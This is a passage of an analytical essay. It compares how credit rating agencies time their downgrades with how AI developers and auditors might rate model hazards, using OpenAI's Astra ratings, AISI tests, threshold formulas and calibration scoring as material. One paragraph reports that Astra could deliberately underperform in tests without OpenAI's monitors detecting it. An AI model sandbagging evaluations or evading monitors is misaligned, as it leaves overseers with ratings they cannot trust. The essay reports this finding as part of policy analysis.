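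The comparison is useful because both agencies rated the same companies, so differences between companies do not explain the result. But the agencies differ in method as well as in who pays them. Rapid Ratings calculates its grades from financial statements with a statistical model, while Moody's relies on analysts and committees. A model that updates with every new set of accounts would probably produce downgrades sooner even if the companies paid for it. It would also tend to raise more false alarms, so a study of lag has to count those too.

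Cheng and Neamtiu (2009), in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in Credit Rating Properties*, compared the agencies' ratings before and after 2002, when Enron and other scandals had brought the agencies heavy criticism and the threat of regulation. They found that ratings became timelier, more accurate and less volatile.

Volatility did not rise, as it should have if the agencies had merely traded stability for speed, so Cheng and Neamtiu conclude that the agencies had not been doing their best work before. But analysts may have improved partly because they had better figures to work with after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, tightened the rules on company accounts.

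Micu and colleagues' sample of 30 downgrades also seems to show slow reactions, since only three (10%) mentioned a new development. The 95% range for the true share is about 2% to 27%, so it was probably low. But in some cases the agency may have already reported the news when it placed the issuer on watch, and some of the delay is deliberate, because agencies try to avoid changes they may have to reverse. So although the sample shows that downgrades often follow old news, we can't tell from it how much of the delay was avoidable.

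### The cost of paying attention

Downgrades may come late because reviews are expensive. According to *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found after the mortgage crisis that the agencies had struggled to keep up with the number of deals they had to rate from 2002 onwards. Levin and Coburn list inadequate resources for surveillance (monitoring existing ratings) among the causes of the failure.

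El-Shagi and von Schweinitz (2015) studied the cost of reviews in *Why They Keep Missing*. Most research on government ratings tries to explain which grade a country has. Their paper separates an agency's decision whether to reassess a country from its subsequent choice of grade. Separating these decisions explained the ratings significantly better. Many factors besides a country's economy also influenced whether an agency reassessed it.

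A simple model shows how long a rational rater might go without looking. Let *c* be the cost of a review, *p* the monthly chance that the correct rating changes, and *d* the monthly cost to the rater of having an outdated rating. If the rater reviews every *T* months and a change is equally likely at any time, the rating is out of date for an average of *T*/2 months after a change. The monthly cost is then *c*/*T* + *pdT*/2, which is lowest when

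*T* = √(2*c*/(*pd*))

This ignores the small chance of two changes between reviews. With invented values of $20,000 for *c*, 1% for *p* and $40,000 for *d*, the best interval is ten months, so the rater catches a change five months late on average. The best interval falls to five months if risks change four times as fast or if a test costs a quarter as much.

Incentives matter because *d* counts only the harm that the rater bears. If outdated ratings cost society $40,000 a month but the rater only $10,000, the rater will review every 20 months instead of every 10. The rater can do this without being dishonest or even aware of a conflict of interest. This matters for AI because the public would bear most of the harm from an outdated hazard rating.

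### Who pays the rater

The usual, cruder explanation is that agencies delay downgrades to keep the clients who pay them. Carl Levin, who led the Senate investigation into mortgage ratings, accused the agencies of letting Wall Street influence their analysis "for the money". In a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, he noted that the three biggest agencies doubled their revenues between 2002 and 2007.

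Covitz and Harrison (2003) tested this explanation for corporate bonds in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation*. They measured how much of a bond's price change around a downgrade happened before the agency acted. If agencies protected their most valuable clients, investors should have seen those clients' downgrades coming for longer. They found no evidence of this, and the agencies seemed to care more about their reputation for accuracy than about protecting those clients.

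Cheng and Neamtiu's results also indicate that payment cannot be the only cause of delay, because companies paid for their ratings both before and after 2002, yet timeliness improved. Moody's was ready to downgrade Enron despite the company's importance, and the Senate staff accepted Moody's reasons for not going ahead.

The most likely reason payment mattered so much for mortgage securities is that the clients were different. A typical company provides only a small share of an agency's revenue, and the agency would risk its reputation with every investor by favouring that company. But a few investment banks put together a large share of the mortgage deals, so a bank that disliked one rating could take its next ten deals to another agency. Levin and Coburn's evidence of pressure from banks and competition for market share fits this account.

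A rater's incentives depend on who pays it, how much of its income comes from one client, whether that client can choose another rater, and how soon anyone would notice a bad rating.

### What pressure from regulators does

Before the mortgage crisis, US rules restricted some institutions to investment-grade securities, which gave both banks and investors a reason to want high ratings. By contrast, Cheng and Neamtiu's study suggests that the threat of new rules after 2002 made the rating agencies work harder.

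The next round of pressure, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, was less successful. It increased the agencies' legal liability for bad ratings. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* that the agencies then gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and that their downgrades were less informative. An agency that expects punishment only for missed defaults can protect itself by giving every borrower a lower rating.

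A regulator that wants timely AI hazard ratings faces the same problem. If it punishes developers or auditors only for ratings that were too low, it may end up with many models rated at the highest level and no way to tell which are dangerous.

### When OpenAI rated Astra Critical

An AI developer that rates its own models is in the position Enron would have been in if it had graded its own bonds. It sees the evidence first but has the most to lose from a worse rating, so it could be the first rater to downgrade its models or the last. Finding out which requires comparing the dates of its downgrades with those of other raters.

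OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra is the best-documented case. The last column of the table counts days from that rating.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical | −26 |
| 7 August | OpenAI publishes this conclusion | −25 |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | 0 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra | 2 |
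| 10–13 November | AISI tests a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra | 70–73 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical | 77 |
| 1 December | AISI publishes results for both models | 91 |

The rating came two days before the release. At release, only a limited group of organisations got access, and paying customers had to wait a few more days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The rating was not late relative to the release or to AISI's published tests.

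However, the 91 days before AISI's results do not measure how far ahead OpenAI was. AISI's simulated network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and a test's publication date does not show when the tested ability first appeared. Other outside evidence was available much sooner. By early September, Irregular had published average success rates on realistic attack scenarios of 59% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

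AISI's evidence also has limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. No security team was watching the network. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the models move through a protected network than of how well they get into one from outside or escape notice.

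They still fit one of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical fairly well, since in AISI's view the models carried out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. AISI also notes that Sol, which failed every attempt, might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's rating was late for its own staff. A Critical model needs strong safeguards during development, so the relevant date is when Astra first had the ability, which may be well before its release. On 7 August OpenAI said the evidence came from tests "over the past few days", but Astra was already in training when OpenAI paused some of its work after the Hugging Face break-in. Astra's system card gives no date for the model's first use inside the company.

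The published dates don't show whether OpenAI tested Astra as soon as the ability appeared or weeks later. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the date of each major saved version of the model, the date of its first cybersecurity test and the date staff first used it.

If a panel judged that the research model from the Hugging Face break-in was already Critical on 11 July, OpenAI would have had a Critical model 52 days before it first used that rating. This would be a missing rating for the research model, not a late one for Astra.

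OpenAI's later ratings leave outsiders less time to check them. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released the model. In it, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. GPT-6 Astra had been below that level. A rating published on launch day may be accurate, but most outsiders cannot examine it before customers start using the model.

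### How AI hazard ratings could fail

The causes of the credit failures all have counterparts in AI. A developer may fail to act on new evidence about an old model, just as the agencies left their old mortgage ratings unchanged. The remedy is to run each new test on every older model still in use, as AISI did when it tested Sol alongside the newer models. If that is too expensive, the rater can start with the models with the most users or the weakest safeguards.

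A first rating may also be wrong because the test cannot detect the hazard. Developers share benchmarks, so one faulty test could make many ratings wrong at once, much as inadequate data affected the ratings of thousands of mortgage securities. If several developers rate their models below High using the same test, their ratings are not independent.

In AI, the model itself may hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. This result came from adversarial experiments in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade the monitors, and other OpenAI tests suggested that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol. Still, an honest developer could publish a rating that is too low because its model deliberately underperformed. Penalties for lying might have deterred Enron's executives, but they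 would not prevent this kind of error.

### Outside auditors

Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed remedy in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They define auditing as rigorous third-party checks of a developer's safety and security claims, with secure access to non-public information. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. These range from an audit of limited duration at the lowest level to continuous verification at the highest, which should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

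A short audit can catch a wrong first rating, because the auditor can check the tests and reasoning behind it, but not a late reaction that begins after the auditor leaves. Continuous verification could catch a late reaction, though it would cost more and give the auditor access to a developer's most valuable secrets. For developers that release a new model every few months, an annual audit would be out of date for most of the year.

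The companies are making commitments faster than standards are being set. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement implements a voluntary accord that the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some companies may choose an auditor before anyone has settled what it should check.

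Outside auditors don't guarantee timely ratings. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the figures that Enron later had to correct. If an AI developer chooses its auditor, pays it and can replace it, the auditor has much the same conflict of interest as a credit agency. The conflict could be worse, because there are only six companies to audit, compared with the thousands of borrowers that Moody's and S&P rate, so an auditor could depend on one large client.

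A government institute such as AISI depends on developers for early access, though not for income. Independent testing also does not always produce a public warning in time. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the model's release and published the results two weeks after it.

A fixed multi-year contract would make it harder for a developer to dismiss an auditor over an unwelcome finding. It should also let the auditor demand a new assessment when evidence changes and set a deadline for publishing the outcome. To avoid the false alarms that followed Dodd-Frank, whoever supervises the auditors should record unnecessary warnings as well as missed hazards. Above all, auditors need dated test results for every major version of a model, including those the developer never releases. An auditor with those records could find out when Astra first met the Critical definition.

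## The trade-off between accurate and stable ratings

Some of the delay in credit ratings is deliberate. Moody's changes a rating only when it thinks it is unlikely to reverse the change soon afterwards, so it sometimes keeps a rating that no longer fits the latest evidence. Whether raters of AI hazards should copy this policy depends on what people do when a rating changes and how often a risk returns to its old level.

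### Why users want stability

According to Cantor and Mann, stability matters because people act on rating changes and some of those actions are expensive to undo. Suppose a fund that may hold only investment-grade debt owns $10 million of a company's bonds. A rating agency downgrades the company to speculative grade, so the fund sells. Two months later the agency reverses the downgrade and the fund buys the bonds back. If each trade costs 1% of the bonds' value, the fund has lost $200,000. The company may lose more. If it cannot borrow during those months, it may have to close parts of its business, and a later upgrade will not restore them.

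Investors disagree about how much stability they want. Moody's consulted the market in 2002 and concluded that users preferred its ratings as they were. But *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability, rating timeliness* (Altman and Rijken, 2005) cites a 1998 survey in which 70% of investors wanted ratings to reflect recent changes in default risk even if these were likely to reverse within a year. Another survey, from 2002, also found investors dissatisfied with how slowly ratings changed. A fund manager whose rules force a sale after a downgrade has good reason to prefer stability, while an investor who uses ratings only as information does not. The people who attend meetings with a rating agency may also differ from those who answer surveys.

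### Rating through the cycle and at a point in time

A point-in-time rating reflects a borrower's risk under present conditions, including those that will probably pass. A through-the-cycle rating reflects only the part of the risk that the rater expects to last. Suppose a shipping company has a 0.2% chance of defaulting within a year when trade is good and a 2.5% chance in a recession. Its point-in-time rating might move between BBB and B, while its through-the-cycle rating could stay at BB.

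Kalkbrener and Packham define this distinction formally. Point-in-time grades follow the probability of default, so borrowers change grade as the economy changes. In a through-the-cycle system, movement between grades does not depend on the economy, but the default rate within each grade can. This is roughly what happened to S&P's B category, whose default rate was far higher in 2009 than in 2007.

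Banks need both kinds of rating. Regulators prefer through-the-cycle ratings for setting capital requirements, because requirements that fell in booms and rose in recessions would push banks to cut lending when the economy was weakest. But accounting standards make banks use current conditions and forecasts to estimate their losses.

*Can rating agencies look through the cycle?*, by Löffler, gives evidence that "through the cycle" ratings are not stable merely because agencies rarely check them. Löffler took estimates of companies' default risk based on share prices and used statistical filters to split them into a long-run trend and temporary movements. Moody's ratings helped to identify the trend, even though the filters also used later data that the agency did not have. The ratings also predicted changes in the market estimates up to three years ahead.

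This suggests that the agency can partly distinguish lasting changes from temporary ones. Most of the fluctuations in the data came from individual companies rather than the economy as a whole, so "cycle" is a slightly misleading word for them.

### Löffler's model of waiting

A rater can also make its ratings more stable by changing them only when the evidence is well past the boundary between two grades. Löffler (2002), in *Avoiding the rating bounce*, modeled how much delay this causes.

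In the model, a borrower's credit quality is a number that follows a random walk, moving up or down each month by a random amount that doesn't depend on earlier moves. The total change over a year has a standard deviation of 1. The rating scale has 17 grades, each a band 0.908 wide. Löffler chose this width so that a borrower in the middle of a band has a 35% chance of being in the same band a year later.

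Suppose a borrower's credit quality has just crossed the boundary between two grades, and the rater changes the borrower's grade at once. A year later, there is a 50% chance that credit quality is back on the old side of the boundary, and only an 18% chance that it has gone on to the next grade or beyond. A rater that reacts to every crossing will therefore reverse many of its changes, even if it measures credit quality perfectly.

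Löffler's rater avoids this by setting a limit, *p*, on the chance that credit quality will be back across the boundary after *m* years. If credit quality has passed the boundary by a distance *d*, that chance is Φ(−*d*/√*m*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The rater therefore waits until

*d* ≥ −Φ⁻¹(*p*) × √*m*

For a 20% limit and a one-year period, the distance is 0.842, almost the width of a grade. A borrower can cross nearly all of the next band before its rating changes, so the rule makes neighbouring grades harder to tell apart.

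The rule also produces ratings momentum. A borrower that has just been downgraded under it is 0.842 past the boundary. To regain its old rating, it must move 1.684, back to the boundary and 0.842 beyond it, while a second downgrade takes a move of only 0.908. The chance that credit quality has moved far enough after a year is about 5% for the reversal and 18% for the second downgrade, even though the random walk has no momentum.

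Löffler simulated 10,000 ten-year histories for each of nine combinations of *p* and *m*. Every borrower started in the middle of the BB grade, with a 0.94% chance of default within a year. The table shows four of the combinations and, for comparison, raters that change ratings without waiting.

| Rater's policy | Distance past the boundary | Ratings unchanged after a year | Same-direction changes per opposite change | Median default risk a month before a downgrade |
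|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change at once | 0 | 35% | 0.39 | 1.04% |
| 30% limit, 3 months | 0.262 | 38% | 0.98 | 1.16% |
| 20% limit, 6 months | 0.595 | 55% | 1.71 | 1.30% |
| 20% limit, 1 year | 0.842 | 70% | 2.20 | 1.65% |
| 10% limit, 1 year | 1.282 | 87% | 4.01 | 2.41% |
| Review twice a year, then change at once | 0 | not reported | 0.80 | 1.16% |

Across the nine policies, waiting raised one-year stability from 35% to between 38% and 87%, and the ratio of same-direction to opposite changes from 0.39 to between 0.98 and 4.01. An earlier study of real bond ratings from 1970 to 1985 found an average ratio of 1.75 across groups of issuers, close to the result for a 20% limit over six months.

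The last column measures how far a rating lags behind the risk. One month before its downgrade, the typical borrower's default risk had reached 1.16% under twice-yearly reviews. The risk rose higher under eight of the nine waiting policies and reached the same level under the ninth. An agency that checks its borrowers every month but waits to avoid reversals can therefore be slower to downgrade them than one that checks only in January and July.

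Rare reviews don't explain momentum either, since the ratio stays below 1 even if the rater reviews ratings only once a year. This makes deliberate waiting a better explanation of the pattern in real ratings, though Löffler accepts that a rater who takes in news slowly could also produce stable ratings and predictable changes.

### What stability costs in accuracy

Cantor and Mann describe the trade-off between accuracy and stability as a frontier, the highest accuracy a rater can achieve at each level of stability. A rater inside the frontier can improve one without giving up the other, for example by no longer reacting to news unrelated to credit risk. Once it reaches the frontier, it has to give up some of one to gain more of the other.

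To draw a frontier, they used default estimates that Moody's KMV, a Moody's business, calculates from companies' share prices and debts. They converted these estimates into market-implied ratings for 1999 to 2005 and compared them with Moody's own ratings. The sample had 2,820 issuers, of which 299 defaulted. They measured accuracy by the one-year accuracy ratio and stability by the share of ratings that stay the same over a year.

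| Ratings | Accuracy ratio | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Market-implied | 84.6% | 13.7% |
| Moody's | slightly over 80% | slightly over 78% |

The market-implied ratings were a few points more accurate, but they changed 18 times for every change by Moody's. Cantor and Mann then made them steadier with filters. If the market-implied rating has been on the same side of the filtered rating for *N* months and is now *g* notches away, the filtered rating moves only when

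*g*^*a* × *N*^(1 − *a*) ≥ *b*

Only the size of the gap counts when *a* is 1, only its persistence counts when *a* is 0, and both count equally when *a* is ½. For instance, a new gap of four notches scores 4 on size alone, 1 on persistence alone and 2 when both count equally. A one-notch gap that has lasted nine months scores 1, 9 and 3 respectively.

The filter based on size alone worked best, because it could match the accuracy of any other filter with more stable ratings. One reason is that borrowers in Löffler's model follow a random walk. A borrower's current position then contains all the information about where it will be next, so the time it has spent past a boundary doesn't improve the prediction.

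To make the market-implied ratings as stable as Moody's, Cantor and Mann had to ignore every gap of less than five notches. With that filter, Moody's ratings were slightly more accurate than the market-implied ones. The result favors Moody's, but Moody's was studying its own product, and another part of its business produced the competing ratings. Cantor and Mann concede that a more sophisticated filter might have done better. Their conclusion that the results gave no reason to change Moody's practices also goes further than the evidence, because a frontier shows which combinations of accuracy and stability are possible, not which one investors would choose.

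Altman and Rijken, two academics, reached a less flattering result. They built a statistical model that predicts default from six facts about a company, such as its profits, size and market value, and compared it with S&P's ratings of 1,629 companies from 1981 to 2001. They sorted companies by the model's predictions into grades, with as many companies in each grade as S&P had.

Ratings from a one-year version of the model changed in 39.6% of quarters. Weighting the six facts as S&P does, with more emphasis on the long run, reduced this to 27%. Adding a cautious policy on changes reduced it to 5.4%, close to S&P's actual 5.6%. Caution about changes therefore contributes much more to stability than looking through the cycle does. *How rating agencies achieve rating stability* (Altman and Rijken, 2004) had found the same.

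The policy that best reproduced S&P's behaviour leaves a rating unchanged until credit quality has shifted by 1.8 notches. It then moves the rating only part of the way towards the new credit quality, 70% for a downgrade and 60% for an upgrade. Under this policy, a company whose credit quality had fallen by three notches would be downgraded by about two.

S&P's downgrades came 0.56 years later than the one-year model's, and its upgrades 0.79 years later. Its accuracy ratio for predicting defaults within a year was six percentage points lower. Altman and Rijken attribute a loss of eight points to S&P's long-term focus and its caution in changing ratings, and a gain of two to its better information. Over six years, S&P's accuracy ratio was about one point higher, because temporary fluctuations matter less over a longer period. Relying on stable ratings therefore sacrifices little accuracy for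 someone who lends for six years, but much more for someone who lends for one.

Waiting can also make the eventual change larger. Kiff argues in *Sovereign credit ratings* that smoothing can "bottle up" downgrades until they come as a cliff, a sudden large drop. Between January 2007 and June 2010, six governments with investment-grade ratings fell by three or more notches within 12 months. One was Iceland, which Moody's cut by seven notches, from Aaa to Baa1. These examples are suggestive at best, since Iceland's banking system collapsed in 2008 and even an unsmoothed rating would have dropped steeply. *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, a more general IMF study by Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher (2013), found that through-the-cycle ratings were steadier at first but prone to cliffs, and worse at predicting defaults.

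Kiff and Kisser's *Rating Through-the-Cycle* (2018) examined the through-the-cycle ratings that banks assign to their own borrowers and found no evidence that stability made the ratings less accurate. One possible reason is that many of the banks used methods that could still be improved in both accuracy and stability.

*The stability and accuracy of credit ratings* (Viegas de Carvalho, Laux and Pereira, 2014) found that Moody's and S&P were no more accurate in periods when they changed more ratings. The paper measured volatility as the square root of the average squared rating change, in notches, over each quarter from 1994 to 2011. If 90 of 100 companies keep their ratings and the other ten move by two notches, volatility is √(40/100), or 0.63, which is about the average for S&P.

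This is only weak evidence against a trade-off, because few companies default in any one quarter. Moody's quarterly accuracy ratio ranged from about zero to 0.99, and so much noise could easily hide a real effect. The result still shows that a burst of rating changes is not in itself a sign of better ratings. Viegas de Carvalho and colleagues found that the bursts tended to come in recessions and just before companies issued a lot of new bonds. The link to recessions fits badly with a pure through-the-cycle policy.

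### How investors treat reversals and missed defaults

Moody's share price gives some idea of which mistakes cost the agency most. Löffler (2011), in *Can Market Discipline Work in the Case of Rating Agencies?*, examined the price from 1998 to 2010. On the 90 days when Moody's reversed a rating change it had made within the previous three months, its shares fell by an average of 0.41% after adjusting for market movements. If the reversals caused these falls and the falls were permanent, together they reduced the company's value by about 31%.

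That total is probably too high. About four-fifths of it came from 26 days with either several reversals or one involving a government or a very large company. Over a longer window around those days, the share price was too noisy to show whether the losses lasted.

Moody's shares also fell when a company defaulted within six months of having an investment-grade rating, but only from July 2007 onwards, during the financial crisis. Löffler found no reaction in the earlier period, which includes Enron's collapse. The shares also did not react reliably to large rating changes or to several changes in the same direction.

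So for most of the period, a manager who cared about the share price had a reason to avoid reversals and little reason to hurry a downgrade. An AI developer that rates its own models may have similar incentives, because reversing a published level is embarrassing and easy to see, while a level six months out of date may never be noticed.

### When waiting makes sense for AI

Credit agencies wait before changing a rating because a company's credit often recovers, because users' reactions are costly to undo, and because new information about a company mostly comes with time. Each reason is weaker for AI hazard ratings, though not for every kind of AI hazard rating.

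If capability keeps rising, a hazard that has crossed a boundary is unlikely to go back. Löffler's formula can include this. Suppose that hazard rises by μ a year on average, on top of random moves with a standard deviation of 1. The distance that the rater has to wait for then becomes:

- for a worsening change, −Φ⁻¹(*p*) × √*m* − μ*m*;
- for an easing change, −Φ⁻¹(*p*) × √*m* + μ*m*.

With a 20% limit, a period of one year and a trend of 0.3, the distance falls from 0.842 to 0.542 for a worsening change and rises to 1.142 for an easing one. If the trend is 0.842 or more, a rater has no reason to wait before a worsening change. Nobody has estimated the trend for AI hazards in these units, but its direction alone shows that a rater who uses the same threshold both ways will be too slow to raise a rating and too quick to lower it.

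The trend matters less for risk after safeguards, which rises when someone finds a way round a model's refusals and falls again when the developer blocks it. In Concordia AI's index, which gives models credit for refusing, several Chinese developers' scores rose and then declined. A through-the-cycle rating would leave out a weakness that the developer will fix within days. That might suit a customer choosing a supplier for two years, but an attacker may exploit the weakness before it is fixed, so the people who run the safeguards need a point-in-time rating.

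How costly it is to undo a response varies even more.

| Response to a rating change | How hard it is to undo | Case for waiting first |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor users more closely, or limit some abilities to approved customers | Easy, often within days | Weak |
| Delay a release | The release can still go ahead, but the lost time is gone | Moderate |
| Rebuild the security of a data centre | The money is spent | Stronger, unless the danger is immediate |
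| Publish a model's weights after an easing change | Impossible | Very strong |

The last row concerns the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can keep a copy, so a worse rating later cannot bring the model back under control. Credit has no close equivalent, since even a fund that sold a bond at a bad price can usually buy it back.

AI raters also have a way to learn faster than credit raters. Cantor and Mann justify waiting partly because the meaning of news about a company becomes clear only gradually, but an AI rater can often run the test again. Suppose a model solves 60% of a certain kind of task in the long run and the threshold for a higher level is 65%. On a test of 20 tasks, it will reach the threshold by luck 42% of the time, and the next test may well reverse the result. On 200 tasks, it will reach the threshold only about 8% of the time.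 The extra tasks might take a few days, while waiting six months for a second small test would add very little information.

The size filter did best on market prices, but persistence is useful here because a small test is noisy, and several results on the same side of a threshold are better evidence than one. A rater can get those results in a week if it doesn't have to wait for its next scheduled review.

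### One rule with two thresholds

A hypothetical rater scores the cybersecurity hazard of the most dangerous model a developer offers, with safeguards off. A score of 0 marks the boundary between High and Critical, and higher scores mean greater hazard. The score has an upward trend of 0.3 a year, and the rater reviews it every two months.

The rater decides that it can accept a 40% chance that a worsening change will look unnecessary six months later, but only a 5% chance that an easing change will look premature. The formulas give these thresholds:

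- raise to Critical at 0.253 × √0.5 − 0.15, or 0.03 above the boundary;
- lower to High at 1.645 × √0.5 + 0.15, or 1.31 below it.

The table compares this rule with two others. One changes the rating at every crossing. The other is Löffler's original rule with a 20% limit over six months, which requires 0.595 in either direction before changing the rating. The score falls in the second half because the developer gradually withdraws its most capable models and tools.

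| Month | Score | Change at once | Same threshold both ways | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | High | High | High |
| 2 | +0.10 | Critical | High | Critical |
| 4 | −0.15 | High | High | Critical |
| 6 | +0.30 | Critical | High | Critical |
| 8 | +0.70 | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| 10 | +0.20 | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| 12 | −0.30 | High | Critical | Critical |
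| 14 | −0.80 | High | High | Critical |
| 16 | −1.35 | High | High | High |

Changing the rating at once results in four changes, while each of the other rules results in two. If each score holds until the next review, the single threshold leaves the model rated too low for four months and too high for two. The rule with two thresholds never rates it too low but rates it too high for six months.

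The best rule depends on how bad unnecessary safeguards, missing safeguards and rating changes are. Suppose a month of unnecessary safeguards has a penalty of 1, a month without necessary ones a penalty of 10, and each rating change a penalty of *k*. The totals are then 4*k* for changing at once, 42 + 2*k* for the single threshold and 6 + 2*k* for the two thresholds. The two-threshold rule beats changing at once if a rating change is worse than three months of unnecessary safeguards, while the single threshold beats changing at once only if a rating change is worse than 21 months. On this path, the single threshold does worse than the two-threshold rule for any value of *k*.

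Other paths would give other break-even points, and the example assumes that the rater knows the score exactly. But if missing safeguards do much more harm than unnecessary ones, being equally cautious about raising and lowering ratings will usually be a poor choice. If rating changes themselves also do little harm, the rater has little reason to wait before making them.

A rater that worries even more about missing hazards can accept a more than 50% chance that a worsening change will look unnecessary. With a limit of 70%, the first threshold becomes −0.52, so the rater raises the rating while its best estimate is still on the High side. Anthropic and OpenAI have in effect done this when they applied a higher level as a precaution.

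Using two thresholds makes a published level harder to interpret. In the example, a rating of Critical is compatible with any score above −1.31, and a reader can't tell a model that has just crossed the boundary from one that was dangerous a year ago and has since improved almost enough for its rating to be eased. Löffler recommends that credit agencies disclose how far credit quality has to move before they change a rating, or replace their grades with a continuous scale. An AI rater could publish both thresholds and the current score next to the level. A regulator could then tie slow, expensive obligations to the level, while a security team that can change its safeguards overnight could follow the score. Altman and Rijken's results support using both kinds of information. When they averaged S&P's ratings with those from a bankruptcy model, the accuracy ratio over three years was 75.9%,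 compared with 73.0% for S&P alone and 72.6% for the bankruptcy model alone.

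## Scoring ratings for calibration

An accuracy ratio such as Altman and Rijken's 75.9% measures only how well ratings rank companies. If a bank assigned a default probability to each grade and then divided all those probabilities by ten, the ratio would not change, but the bank would set aside far too little money for losses.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If ratings are well calibrated, about 5% of the companies given a 5% chance of default will default. The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems*, a report by banking supervisors, treats ranking and calibration as separate tasks and finds that calibration is harder to check.

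### Ranking ten models

Suppose a rater grades ten AI models, and outside testers then spend a year trying to confirm a specified dangerous capability in each. They confirm it in four.

| Level | Models | Capability confirmed within a year | Running share of all models | Running share of confirmed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | 2 | 20% | 50% |
| High | 3 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| Below High | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

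The last two columns give the points of a cumulative accuracy profile, which plots the share of outcome events found so far against the share of models covered, starting with the worst-rated. Guessing would produce a diagonal line on average, while a perfect rater would put all four confirmed models in the first four places.

The accuracy ratio is the area between the rater's curve and the diagonal, divided by the area between the perfect curve and the diagonal. The area is 0.675 under the rater's curve, 0.8 under the perfect curve and 0.5 under the diagonal, so the ratio is 0.175/0.3, or 0.58.

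Counting pairs gives the same number. Pairing each of the four confirmed models with each of the six others makes 24 pairs. The confirmed model has the worse rating in 16 pairs, the better rating in two and the same rating in six, so the result is (16 − 2)/24, or 0.58. *The Gini–Bayes Connection* (Burakov, 2026) shows that the two methods always agree. A common shortcut, doubling the area under the curve and subtracting one, gives 0.35 here because it works only when outcome events are rare.

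The accuracy ratio is unstable when there are few events. S&P Global Ratings' one-year ratio for financial companies rose from 78.1% in 2023 to 96.2% in 2024, although eight companies defaulted in each year. Two of the companies that defaulted in 2023 had started the year at investment grade, and none of those that defaulted in 2024 had. The Basel Committee calculated that if the true ratio is 0.5 and a sample has ten defaults, the 95% range can be more than 1 wide, which is more than the difference between a random ranking (0) and a perfect one (1). With 500 defaults, the range is at most about 0.15 wide.

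### Perfect ranking with wrong probabilities

Now suppose the rater had placed exactly the four confirmed models at Critical and the other six below High. The accuracy ratio would be 1, even if the rater had said Critical meant a 4% chance of confirmation within a year and below High meant 1%. With those probabilities, the expected number of confirmed models is 4 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.01 = 0.22, but four were confirmed. A regulator who relied on those probabilities would have treated the most dangerous models as nearly safe.

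Burakov uses the same kind of curve to look for errors in calibration. Burakov draws the actual curve and the one that the stated probabilities imply, which counts a borrower with a 30% chance of default as 0.3 of a default. In one example, two models rank borrowers identically and both have an actual accuracy ratio of 0.59. One model's probabilities imply a ratio of 0.58, while the other's imply 0.78 because they are too extreme.

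The curves alone can't show whether every probability is too low by the same factor, because dividing them all by ten doesn't change any borrower's share of the expected defaults. Researchers therefore also have to compare the expected number of events with the actual number.

### What a testable grade needs

Published AI hazard levels can't be tested for calibration because they include no numerical forecast. A testable grade needs a probability, an outcome and a time horizon. For example, a rater could state that High means a 10% chance that outside testers will confirm the capability within 12 months. Without a time horizon, the rater can always say it is too early to tell.

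The horizon affects ranking as well. S&P's long-run accuracy ratio for financial companies is 80.4% over one year and 59.7% over seven.

A rater can supply the probability separately from the grade. Moody's, for example, uses its grades in a statistical model that forecasts how many speculative-grade companies will default over the next 12 months. Metz, who developed the model, compared its forecasts with what happened:

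| Start of the 12 months | Defaults expected | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | 98 | 86 |
| August 2008 | 132 | 238 |
| September 2008 | 214 | 252 |

The August forecast came six weeks before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Since the comparison tests the ratings and the model together, it can't show which of them caused the forecast error.

Some AI forecasts already meet all three requirements. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by 31 December 2026. Cotra's criterion is that the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. In the same post, Cotra gave a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control over AI by that date.

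### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared difference between the stated probability of an event and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the rater of the ten models takes a Critical rating to mean a probability of 90%, a High rating 30% and a rating below High 10%.

- The two Critical models add (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, each.
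- The confirmed High model adds 0.49, and the other two add 0.09 each.
- The confirmed model below High adds 0.81, and the other four add 0.01 each.

The total is 1.54, so the Brier score is 0.154.

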